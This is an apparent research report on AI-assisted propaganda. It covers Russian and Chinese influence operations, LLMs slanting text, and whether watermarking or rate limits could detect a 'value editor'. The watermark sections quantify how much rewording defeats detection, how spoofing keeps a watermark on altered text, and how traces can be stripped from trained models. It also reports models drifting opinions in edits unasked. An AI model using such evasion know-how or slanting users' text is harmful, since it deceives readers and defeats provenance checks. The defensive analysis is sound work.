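Nobody has publicly reported using a trained value editor. Many people have rewritten others' text to change its slant, but they used paid staff, ordinary instructions to commercial chatbots, or open models with their refusals removed. The closest known case to West and Aydin's proposal is a propagandist in Moscow who wanted to train a model on Russian state news.

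### A rewritten encyclopedia

Ruwiki is a Russian online encyclopedia that started in June 2023 as a copy of the Russian-language Wikipedia. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, used to head Wikipedia's support organisation in Russia. He told the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) that adapting the articles to Russian law begins with "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt" and later involves lawyers.

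*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan et al., 2025) compares 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia articles with their copies on Ruwiki, the fork. Both sites keep every page's full history, so the researchers could find the last version the two shared and extract the changes Ruwiki's editors had made since. By September 2023 the editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75%. About 18,500 of these had changes to the text, and the others had changes only to elements such as tags, references and formatting. Another 0.92% of the articles were unavailable on Ruwiki, and the remaining 97% were exact copies.

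Ruwiki's editors chose important articles to change. The originals of the changed pages account for 14.2% of all page views on the Russian Wikipedia, which measures interest in the subjects, not Ruwiki's own readership. Wikipedia's volunteers also undid damaging edits to these pages almost twice as often as to the others, which suggests that the subjects are contentious. Ruwiki changed 77.5% of the pages linked to both Russia and Ukraine.

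About 44% of the changes the team could classify concerned the war in Ukraine. The largest group, 24%, reassigned occupied places from Ukraine to Russia, for example by replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic". Another 11% changed the terminology, removing words such as "invasion" and "war", and 8% altered what articles said about sanctions. Much of the remainder was routine upkeep, such as age labels on pages about adult films. These shares are approximate because the same small language model summarised the edits, helped to sort them and checked the sorting.

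An edit can be as small as one word. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that Ruwiki's article about the documentary *Navalny* calls the opposition leader a "blogger", where Wikipedia has "politician". The article on George Orwell's *1984* lost its section on the Ministry of Truth. Altered pages are usually much shorter than the originals, so much of the editing is deletion.

This is value editing on a large scale, whatever tools the editors used. It is also very selective, as West and Aydin's scenario requires, since the answer to a citizen's question about bicycles should be left alone. But Ruwiki seems to achieve this with a list of sensitive subjects, some automatic replacements and a staff. Just over half of Ruwiki's edits fall between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC on weekdays, compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that many of Ruwiki's editors are paid, although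 the difference may arise because Wikipedia's volunteers live in more time zones.

An organisation like this doesn't need an aligned model's corrections, because its staff have already produced thousands of pairs, each with a neutral version and one slanted the way the organisation wants.

Keeping such a site current is harder than creating it. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) quotes a Wikimedia Foundation lawyer as saying that forks rarely last because they can't keep their information up to date. An automatic editor could ease that problem by altering new material as it arrives.

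Baker and Bengani mainly discuss a leak of 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. The files include plans for disguised Wikipedia clones aimed at Armenia and Germany. The German project was to have 200,000 pages, but Baker and Bengani report a goal of editing only 100 articles a month. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* puts the figure at about 500 a month, edited by hand. The leak also exposed a fake think tank that rewrites articles from real journals to suit the Kremlin. One of its pieces summarises a French institute's paper but adds its own conclusion that Europe faces a political and economic crisis.

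### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were fictional. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site published invented stories alongside other articles, most of which were probably there to make it look real. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated an invented story about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts.

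*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines 22,889 articles from a propaganda site, covering April to November 2023. Until 20 September the site's operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the Russian state outlet RT and the hard-right American site The Gateway Pundit. After that they took many of their articles from Fox News and Russian state media and had an OpenAI model rewrite them. Notes that the model left in some of the published articles showed that the operators had told it to favour Republicans or to sound cynical about NATO. The rewrites kept enough of the facts, names and quotations for the researchers to trace many of them to their sources.

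In 2023, a commercial model given an ordinary instruction was already doing roughly what a value editor is supposed to do. Evidently the model either didn't refuse or refused too rarely to matter.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had slowed just before the switch, and comparing against that quieter period would have exaggerated the effect. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The study's measure of variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, although the paper calls it almost twice as high. The range probably widened because the operators could now add their slant to mainstream articles instead of depending on sources that already had it.

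The team tested persuasiveness by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers considerably more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

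This is good evidence that rewriting by AI did not make the articles worse. It is weaker evidence about what the rewriting contributed, because nobody in the survey read the unslanted source of a rewritten article. The older articles were also written by professional partisan writers, which makes them a fairly demanding comparison. The operators changed their sources and their method at the same time, so Wack and colleagues can't rule out other causes for some of the increase in output.

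### CopyCop and the move to open models

The security company Recorded Future uses the name CopyCop for a larger network with close ties to DCWeekly. It attributes the network's websites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. Dougan has denied that they belong to a Russian operation (Recorded Future, 2024). According to Russian documents described in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Belton, 2024), an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, gave Dougan money.

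At one stage the network published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. The Russian "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 US election had 400 staff and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The items aren't equivalent, since the troll factory also ran fake personas and Facebook groups, but the saving in labour is obvious.

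Few people seem to have read the results. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that social media users had shared the network's new AI-generated articles little or not at all. The content that did gain an audience was targeted material made by people, Recorded Future also reported that year.

By 2025 the network had probably stopped relying on Western AI companies. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new websites that year and concludes that the operators very likely run their own "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. It includes a login page for privately hosted models on a site tied to Dougan, computer code visible in a television interview, and stray sentences in published articles that are consistent with a Llama model's output.

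Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this explains some of the network's embarrassing mistakes. One article included the model's knowledge cutoff date and its offer to rewrite "the provided text". Another, billed as an exclusive about a planned Russian attack, ended with a note that its tone was "objective and factual".

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for training models "from the Russian perspective". He said he had asked TASS, the state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on. It is unknown whether TASS agreed or anyone trained the model.

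The plan resembles training a value editor in that its target is a large body of slanted writing, but it includes no corrections or pairs. A model trained only on TASS articles would learn to write like TASS, but not to rewrite a given answer while keeping its facts. The plan does show that at least one operator found instructing existing models inadequate and saw training as the solution.

### What OpenAI has reported

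OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of the propagandists it has banned from ChatGPT. Most used it to write, translate or polish text, and few of the published cases involve slanting an existing article. In early 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that placed Spanish-language articles critical of the United States on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

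OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case from Africa. A user who was probably in Russia produced long commentaries that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. African news sites published many of them under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. The operation was much more successful with these articles than on social media, where its most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers.

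The same report describes a small natural experiment in which a user with links to Rybar, a large pro-Russian channel, generated seven posts with one request. Six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts. Better slanting would not have helped the smaller account much.

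In another case, in October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese open models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operation's own computers. The campaign attracted almost no attention online, but the refusal was not the reason.

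Chinese operators still use American models, which is odd given those alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that got round OpenAI's ban on users in China to generate comments and cartoons about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose ChatGPT. The reason could be better quality, habit or convenience. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement.

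Some operators copy articles without rewriting them. The "International Burke Institute", a website at the centre of a Russia-linked campaign, claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI (2026) checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

### Slant in ordinary AI editing

Language models can also shift the slant of a text without being asked. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They instructed the models to improve a person's social media post, or write one from a person's argument, while preserving the original voice and meaning.

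The team used five classifiers per topic to score every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then measured how far the model's version had moved from the original. They excluded versions that switched sides, since few people would publish those. The remaining versions still drifted, mostly in the same direction regardless of who had written the original. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, made posts on atheism less favourable and posts on every other topic more favourable. Other model families showed broadly similar patterns.

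A model's own opinions only partly explain this. The team asked each model for a statement on each topic and found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinion in the statement and the drift in its edits. On atheism, the opinion and the drift pointed in opposite directions. The team also added an ideological viewpoint to the instructions, and the drift changed as expected. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the edits became less favourable to abortion and eventually opposed it.

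This adds to the evidence that an aligned model's corrections may have a slant of their own. It also means one added sentence can control the slant of a rewrite.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked whether such small shifts could add up. They used a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly averages two things: the opinion they started with and the opinions they hear from people they follow. A number called stubbornness, λ, sets the weight of the first. The new element is an AI that edits everything people hear, pulling each opinion part of the way towards a point that the AI treats as neutral. If *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit, the eventual change in the average opinion is

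(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)) × one-off shift

where the one-off shift is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once. The shift grows because people move a little towards the edited opinions they hear, and the AI then edits what they say next. Stubbornness limits the growth by pulling people back to where they began.

Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, the AI's neutral point is 0.8 and each edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way there. The one-off shift is 0.04. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the formula multiplies this shift by about 1.9, so the average settles near 0.48. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7 and the average reaches 0.59.

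The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is balanced across the network. Simulations relaxed those assumptions, using real networks of Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus users and drift estimated from the editing experiment. In the Twitter network, when 60% of the users had AI edit their posts, the final shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The final shift could still be small if the one-off shift was very small. The simulation also leaves out people arguing with edits, reading newspapers or leaving the network. The result shows how amplification could happen, but nobody has measured it in a real population.

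The third part of the study examined "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's added claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and opposed them 10% of the time. Most of the claims added to the pro-life posts supported them, and 4% opposed them.

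The team removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn. Only the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives made a significant difference to the imbalance. Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. The sample is small and covers one topic, and another language model judged the claims. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and X may not have foreseen the effect.

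Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI, is a much larger example of rewriting by a language model. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that many of its articles were nearly identical to Wikipedia's at launch, while others differed in content, framing and tone. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that the two encyclopedias told largely the same stories about the same actors, but Grokipedia's language was more moralising and emphasised conflict more. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that both lean left overall and that Grokipedia is modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

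A rewrite that keeps the story but changes the evaluation is close to the definition of value editing. Comparing finished articles can't show how xAI produced the difference or whether it did so intentionally, but xAI has its own model and would not need a separate editor.

### What a value editor would add

Propagandists in 2026 already have several ways to slant text, which is a strong argument against worrying about one more. DCWeekly used plain instructions, CopyCop runs an open model that doesn't refuse, and the Chinese campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT declined to help. Building a value editor would require collecting corrections, training a model and checking its work, to get a result these operators already get more simply.

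These operations also don't seem to need better text. CopyCop went on publishing articles with the model's notes still in them, and the Burke Institute filled its website with copies. They have trouble finding an audience, and a value editor doesn't help with that.

Cost doesn't favour the editor much either. West and Aydin compared it with training a chatbot from scratch, which only a few organisations can afford. The more relevant comparison now is with downloading an open model for free. Both the editor and the downloaded model need a computer that can run an open model, but the editor's user must also pay for the commercial chatbot whose answers it rewrites.

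The first reason for concern is that a value editor might produce better text. CopyCop's troubles suggest that removing refusals can damage a small model, and Dougan's complaint suggests that a model that doesn't refuse may still lack the desired point of view. A value editor would leave the difficult research and reasoning to an undamaged commercial model. Training the editor could also improve its accuracy, as it did for VISA, although VISA's training directly rewarded keeping the facts. But the editor would be an open model, and a large, recent open model with careful instructions might do equally well.

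The wrapper website is a more plausible use for a value editor than any of the news operations described here. People who use a chatbot every day for work or homework would notice if it were bad at ordinary questions, whereas a few garbled articles in a fake local newspaper do its owner little harm because nobody depends on it. But a state could instead put a good open model behind the website and add its political instructions, as the experiment with Grok's guidelines suggests. The value editor would be attractive only while the blocked chatbot remained noticeably better than the open ones.

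A value editor's most distinctive advantage is concealment, because its operator would never have to tell a commercial model the slant or plan behind their requests. The DCWeekly operators told OpenAI's model what slant they wanted, and the user who targeted Takaichi typed out the whole plan. OpenAI says in a 2025 report that it looks for patterns of behaviour and not just isolated requests, but requests like these make the patterns much easier to find. Someone who used only an open model would be even better hidden, so the advantage applies only to those who want a commercial model's answers.

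A value editor would probably add little to producing slanted news. It could add more to a service that has to answer any question well, if the operator can use a better commercial model but can't openly tell it what to write.

### What outsiders can't see

The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has built a value editor. OpenAI can observe its own users, but not what happens to an answer after it leaves the company's servers. It may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different models for different stages of their work.

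Researchers who study published articles also rely partly on operators' mistakes. They dated DCWeekly's switch to AI partly from notes the model left behind, and much of the evidence about CopyCop's models comes from similar mistakes. A more careful operator would leave fewer traces. Even a complete archive of slanted articles would not show whether a person, an instructed model or a trained editor had produced them. On a wrapper website, each answer might have only one reader.

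Leaked documents avoid some of these difficulties because they record what operators say to one another. The Social Design Agency files run to April 2026 and include plans, chats and performance targets. Published accounts of the files describe human editors with monthly quotas and mention no trained value editor. However, the files concern a single contractor, and an agency that sells its services by the article may have little reason to replace its editors with software.

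## Tests of watermarking as a defence

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer puts in a model's word choices to recognise the model's text later. It could supply some of the evidence that outsiders lack. If a chatbot's text were watermarked, traces might appear in an editor trained on its corrections, or in the slanted answers that the editor produces. Experiments give good reason to expect a trace in the answers but little reason to expect one in the editor. However, a trace in a slanted answer can also make the slant look like the chatbot's own work.

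### How a green list works

The best-known method is from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023). A language model gives every word (strictly, token) in its vocabulary a score and picks the next one at random, favouring high scores. Before each pick, the watermarking program uses the previous word and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a "green list", which contains a share γ of the words, and a "red list", which contains the rest. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green word, and the model then picks as usual.

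The lists change from word to word, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can rebuild them from the text alone, without access to the model, and count the green words. If the text has T words and g of them are green, its score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which text without the watermark would exceed about three times in 100,000.

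Suppose a chatbot's answer has 200 words and γ is 0.5. About 100 of the words would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 140 are green, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7, and the detector flags the answer as watermarked.

If an editor replaces 20 of the words at random, an average of 14 of the old words were green and 10 of the new ones will be, so the count falls to 136 and the score to about 5.1. Each replacement can also change whether the next word counts as green, because that word's list depends on the word before it. If every replacement does this, 40 words are green only by chance. The count then falls to 132 and the score to about 4.5, which is still high enough for the detector to recognise the text.

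The expected score drops below 4 only when the editor has changed about 30 words, or 15% of the answer. Wikipedia's volunteers changed nearly the same share, about four words in 28, when they neutralized biased sentences. An editor that slanted every sentence of a short answer that heavily could therefore make the watermark hard to detect. The watermark stays much easier to detect in longer answers. An 800-word answer with the same share of green words starts with a score of 11.3, and changing 15% of its words lowers the score only to about 7.9.

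Deleting words weakens the watermark less than rewording does, because a deletion disrupts the test only where the remaining text joins. But it also shortens the text, which lowers the score. If an editor removed one side's arguments and left 100 of the original 200 words, the expected score would be about 4.

### Text that is hard to watermark

Text can be watermarked only where the model has some choice about what to write. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whether or not the watermark favours that word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of their watermarked texts of about 200 tokens. The texts they missed were mostly predictable, such as passages the model had memorised.

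Corrective edits probably have the same problem. A model that removes only the slant from a text has to copy most of the words, so it has few word choices in which to leave a pattern. More precise corrections are therefore likely to carry fainter watermarks, which is awkward for developers because West and Aydin expect these corrections to make the best training pairs. A chatbot's ordinary answers should carry a much stronger watermark because the chatbot writes them from scratch.

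Newer methods try to avoid the loss of quality that a bonus for green words can cause. In Google's SynthID-Text, the model draws many candidate words according to its own probabilities, and a knockout tournament whose results depend on the key selects one. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original probability. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta with the same property. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality between its output and unmarked text. But these methods also need several plausible words to choose from, so they leave little trace in predictable text.

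### Traces in a model trained on watermarked text

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can pass on the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had one of Meta's open chat models write 100,000 questions and answers, with and without a green-list watermark. They mixed the two kinds in different proportions, trained an older open model on each mixture, and tested whether the trained model favoured green words.

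The results depended on what the tester knew. The p-values below are the probability that a model with no watermarked training data would score at least as high by chance:

| What the tester has | Share of training data with the watermark | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internals and its training texts | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Only the model's answers, plus its training texts | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
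| The model's internals, but not its training texts | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Only the model's answers | about 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The last row is the most realistic case for a company that suspects a competitor. The test still works there, but it takes roughly 10,000 questions. A second round of training, on text written by people, weakened the evidence from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ but did not remove it.

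The trace fades quickly when the green list depends on more preceding words. Sander and colleagues trained models entirely on watermarked text and tested 30,000 words of the models' answers for the trace. When the list depended on one preceding word, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴. With two words it was 10⁻¹⁰, and with four it was 0.04, which is weak evidence. A model can learn what tends to follow a common word, but it sees any particular sequence of four words too rarely to learn what follows it.

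Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found the same pattern with 200,000 questions and answers from a Chinese open model. They also tested SynthID-Text, whose traces disappeared with fewer preceding words than the green list's. SynthID-Text was clearly detectable with one preceding word, but with two, a million words of the student's output gave a p-value of 0.58, which is no evidence of the watermark. The green list was still detectable with two (p ≈ 10⁻²³) but not with three (p = 0.14). Pan and colleagues also showed that someone who expects a watermark can remove its traces from a trained model with little loss of ability.

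But a short window makes it easier for outsiders to work out the lists and forge the watermark, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*.

A new test from Meta, described in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), works better with long windows. It compares a suspect model's answers with text that the watermarked model generates under its real key and under many decoy keys. The test uses a small neutral model to convert each collection of text into a direction, which is the change to the small model's internal numbers that would make the text more likely. It removes the directions that clean models share, then ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. If the real key ranks first out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

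Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 models trained on one watermarked model's mathematical reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the models with the shortest window and 45% with the longest. The test from Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Compressing the trained models or giving them further reinforcement learning did not hide the trace, but further training on ordinary text could. The test also covers only one subject at a time, so a negative result on mathematics would not rule out training on the watermarked model's political writing.

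### When only the inputs carry the watermark

In all these experiments, the students learned to write watermarked text. A value editor would instead take watermarked corrections as input and learn to write the seed texts, which the adversary supplies and the developer can't mark, so this training wouldn't teach it to favour green words. The editor might even learn to drop some green words, because the words the chatbot adds in a correction are missing from the seed.

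Nobody seems to have published a test in which only a model's training inputs carried a watermark. Existing results give little reason for optimism. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adapts the green list specifically to detect distillation, using a stand-in for the unknown student model, but it too tests for the pattern in the student's output. A trace might remain if the editor also learned to predict its inputs, or if it handled watermarked text differently from other text. Detecting either effect would require a new kind of test.

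Testing an editor would also produce false alarms. Sander and colleagues gave watermarked prompts to models that had never trained on watermarked text. When the models' answers repeated phrases from those prompts, a simple test falsely indicated training, with an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. After the team excluded the repeated phrases, the average rose to 0.42, about what would be expected by chance.

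A value editor repeats most of what it reads, so the simple test would flag almost any editor that processed watermarked answers. Excluding the repeated phrases would fix this but leave few words to test. The developer would also need access to the editor. On West and Aydin's wrapper website, the developer could type in questions but couldn't choose the text that the editor receives, because the chatbot would write it. The account that the website used to relay those questions would probably be a more useful clue.

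### What a surviving watermark proves

The slanted answers themselves are a more promising place to look for a watermark, at least if the editor changes little. Heavier rewriting makes the watermark harder to detect but often doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues paraphrased watermarked texts with a model built for paraphrasing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detectors still recognised 78% to 86% of the texts with a green-list watermark and 85% to 91% of those with SynthID's.

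A detector can also find the watermark when someone puts a few of the chatbot's paragraphs into a longer article. The unmarked text around them lowers the overall score, so the *TextSeal* detector searches for stretches with an unusually high score. It still detected the watermark with high confidence when only a tenth of the document was watermarked, while detectors that scored the whole document failed.

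A company could use the watermark to show that a website was relaying its chatbot's answers. But the watermark shows only where most of the words came from, not whether the chatbot wrote the ones that carry the slant. A reader could easily assume that it did.

Security researchers call the deliberate version of this "piggyback spoofing". Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, had GPT-4 change a few words in watermarked texts to make them false or reverse their meaning. After the edits, 94% of the texts had a watermark score above 4. The team checked 100 of them by hand and found that 92 were fluent and had a false or reversed meaning. One edited text, a short biography of Alan Turing, described him as an American born in 1950, and its score stayed at 5.98.

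Pang and colleagues argue that this weakness is unavoidable because a robust watermark survives edits, and an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning can be as small as one that fixes a typo. They conclude that a robust watermark can't by itself prove that a text is authentic.

Their attacker wants to damage the model's reputation. The operator of a value editor could do the same damage unintentionally, because every lightly edited answer would keep the chatbot's watermark. This might even suit a propagandist, because if a citizen checked the government's version of the war with a detector, it could report that the text came from a respected foreign chatbot.

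More detailed detection would help only a little. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) studies when a detector can identify which words of an edited text still carry evidence of the watermark. Identifying those words could support a fairer verdict, for example that most of a paragraph is the chatbot's and one passage probably isn't.

It would be much harder to show that the chatbot did not write a particular slanted word. In the 200-word example, 70% of the chatbot's words are green, compared with 50% of anyone else's. A red word is therefore only 1.7 times as likely to come from someone else as from the chatbot, before considering anything else about the text. A passage gives better evidence because it combines the evidence from many words, but a slanted passage may contain only one or two new words.

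### Signatures and watermarks that break

Some watermarks are designed to fail when someone alters the text. *Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a digital signature, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The program signs the opening words of an answer, then encodes the signature in its choice of later words, each of which stands for a 0 or a 1. It also adds an ordinary robust watermark. If that watermark is present but the signature fails, the text probably came from the model and someone has changed it.

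The idea behind Bileve's signature is sound, but the signature is too fragile. When Feng and colleagues ran the published code, the signature check failed on 91.1% of unedited texts. Bileve signs the model's tokens, but a detector that receives ordinary text has to split it into tokens again, often in slightly different places. When the detector used the stored tokens instead, every text passed.

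The signature also made the writing much worse, because the program had to choose a word with the right code even when only one word was natural. The text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, was 62.2, compared with 10.3 for Feng and colleagues' own method. Checking one text took 144 seconds. These figures come from Feng and colleagues, whose method competes with Bileve, but they ran Bileve's official software with its default settings.

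The Cocktail system puts two watermarks into every word. The robust watermark depends on the previous word, so an edit affects only a word or two. The fragile one depends on everything written so far. If someone changes the 20th word of a 200-word answer, the fragile test breaks for the 180 words that follow, while the robust test hardly changes. A text that passes both tests is intact, and one that passes only the robust test has been altered. Cocktail also ignores differences that a reader can't see, such as extra spaces, which avoids Bileve's main problem.

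The results below are for news-style texts by a small Llama model. The middle columns give the share of texts that each method correctly traced to the model. The last column gives the share that each method flagged as altered after another model had reversed their positive or negative tone. All figures are for a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Traced, unedited | Traced, paraphrased | Flagged as altered |
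|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed green list | 99.8% | 98.2% | 3.3% |
| Green list that changes with each word | 100% | 86.0% | 5.2% |
| SynthID | 100% | 91.2% | 7.5% |
| Cocktail, with a stronger robust signal | 99.8% | 92.4% | 97.2% |

Across two models and two sets of texts, Cocktail flagged 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts, while no ordinary watermark flagged more than 23.1%. Cocktail's perplexity was within the same range as theirs, so the second watermark seems to reduce text quality only slightly.

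Cocktail could miss a slanted closing sentence, because a change near the end of a text leaves most of the fragile tests intact. It also reacts to any visible change, including a corrected spelling mistake. A quotation that begins halfway through an answer would presumably look altered too, because the detector wouldn't have the words before it. A flag from Cocktail is therefore a reason to look for the original text, but not evidence of bad intent.

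An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tried to make a watermark that breaks only when the meaning changes. They trained a model to turn the meaning of a whole text into a green list. The model learned to produce similar lists for a text and its paraphrase, and different lists when someone had reversed the text's tone or inserted hate speech. A second model then rewrites the text, favouring the green words.

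The paper measured detection on a scale where 100 means every watermarked text scores higher than every unmarked one, and 50 means detection is no better than chance. Its own watermark scored between 96 and 99 on unaltered texts. The score fell to between 29 and 38 after a reversal of tone, and to between 19 and 34 after the insertion of hate speech. Four other watermarks still scored at least 90 after either change, so their detectors would still have attributed the altered texts to the model.

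The new watermark was less reliable after honest paraphrasing, with scores of 67 to 81, though most of the others also did poorly there. Another language model rated the quality of the watermarked texts at 2.82 out of 3, almost the same as for an ordinary green list. The main drawback is probably the extra time, because a chatbot has to write each answer without the watermark and then rewrite it.

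If a value editor rewrote a chatbot's answer, the watermark that depends on meaning would protect the chatbot's developer from blame but destroy the evidence that the text came from the chatbot. Cocktail would preserve that evidence and show that someone had changed the text.

Cocktail should also be better at detecting edits that add a subtle slant. An and colleagues tested large changes, such as turning praise of a prize-winner into contempt. Their model might miss a change from "described as unprincipled" to "exposed as unprincipled", which hardly affects the tone. Cocktail's detection doesn't depend on the meaning of the change. Neither team tested political slant or a trained editor.

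Both designs also need someone to run the detector. A citizen who uses the wrapper website has no particular reason to check its answers, and may not have access to a working detector. Developers have a reason to restrict access to detectors, because Pang and colleagues found that attackers can use a public one to help remove or forge watermarks.

### What companies use and what the law requires

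Pan and colleagues describe SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, as the first text watermark in commercial use. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues. Both are robust watermarks of the general kind that Pang and colleagues warned about, unless the companies have added undisclosed protection against alteration.

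Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form. According to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the purpose is to let people detect that the material is AI-generated or manipulated.

Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *You talkin to me*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in June, gave them this extension. It has now expired, so the duty covers older systems as well. The European Commission has also published a code of practice on marking and labelling AI content, but the code is voluntary, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes.

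The duty is to show that AI produced something. It doesn't require a mark that identifies the particular model or reveals later changes by somebody else, so a company could comply with a watermark that survives slanting but doesn't reveal it. Article 50(2) also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's text. A light correction of a seed text might fall under that exemption, but removing a political argument probably changes the meaning too much.

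The law would apply to a value editor offered in the EU, but a propagandist is unlikely to mark the editor's output. The developer of the underlying open model cannot easily build in a watermark either, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks words and can leave out the watermarking step. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found a partial solution: training the model to write watermarked text by itself. But models stopped doing this after further training on ordinary text, and an adversary would need to train the model further anyway to turn it into a value editor.

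## Evidence on access limits and on refusing to correct

Instead of marking its text, a developer could try to keep an adversary from getting corrections, either by limiting how many one customer can collect or by refusing to make them. Companies strengthened their access limits considerably in 2026, but the largest reported gains protect a model's hidden reasoning, which isn't needed to train a value editor. Refusing to make corrections would take a useful service away from honest users, while an adversary could get corrections elsewhere.

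### Why a cap on requests does little

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. An identity check makes customers prove who they are before they can open or keep using an account. Pattern detection searches many requests and accounts for signs that somebody is collecting answers to train a model.

A rate limit is the simplest of these measures, but the set of corrections needed for training can be very small. ParaDetox contains 20,437 rewrites, SynthDetoxM has 16,000 pairs, and a small detoxifier did fairly well after training on 1,000. At 28 words each, the average sentence length in the Wikipedia collection, 20,000 corrections total 560,000 words, about the length of *War and Peace*.

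Suppose a company allowed each account 100 requests a day. Collecting as many corrections as ParaDetox contains would take almost seven months with one account, but only 11 days with 20. The cap would also prevent a forum from using the chatbot to clean up 1,000 abusive comments a day. Without the cap, that forum would collect more corrections than ParaDetox contains within three weeks.

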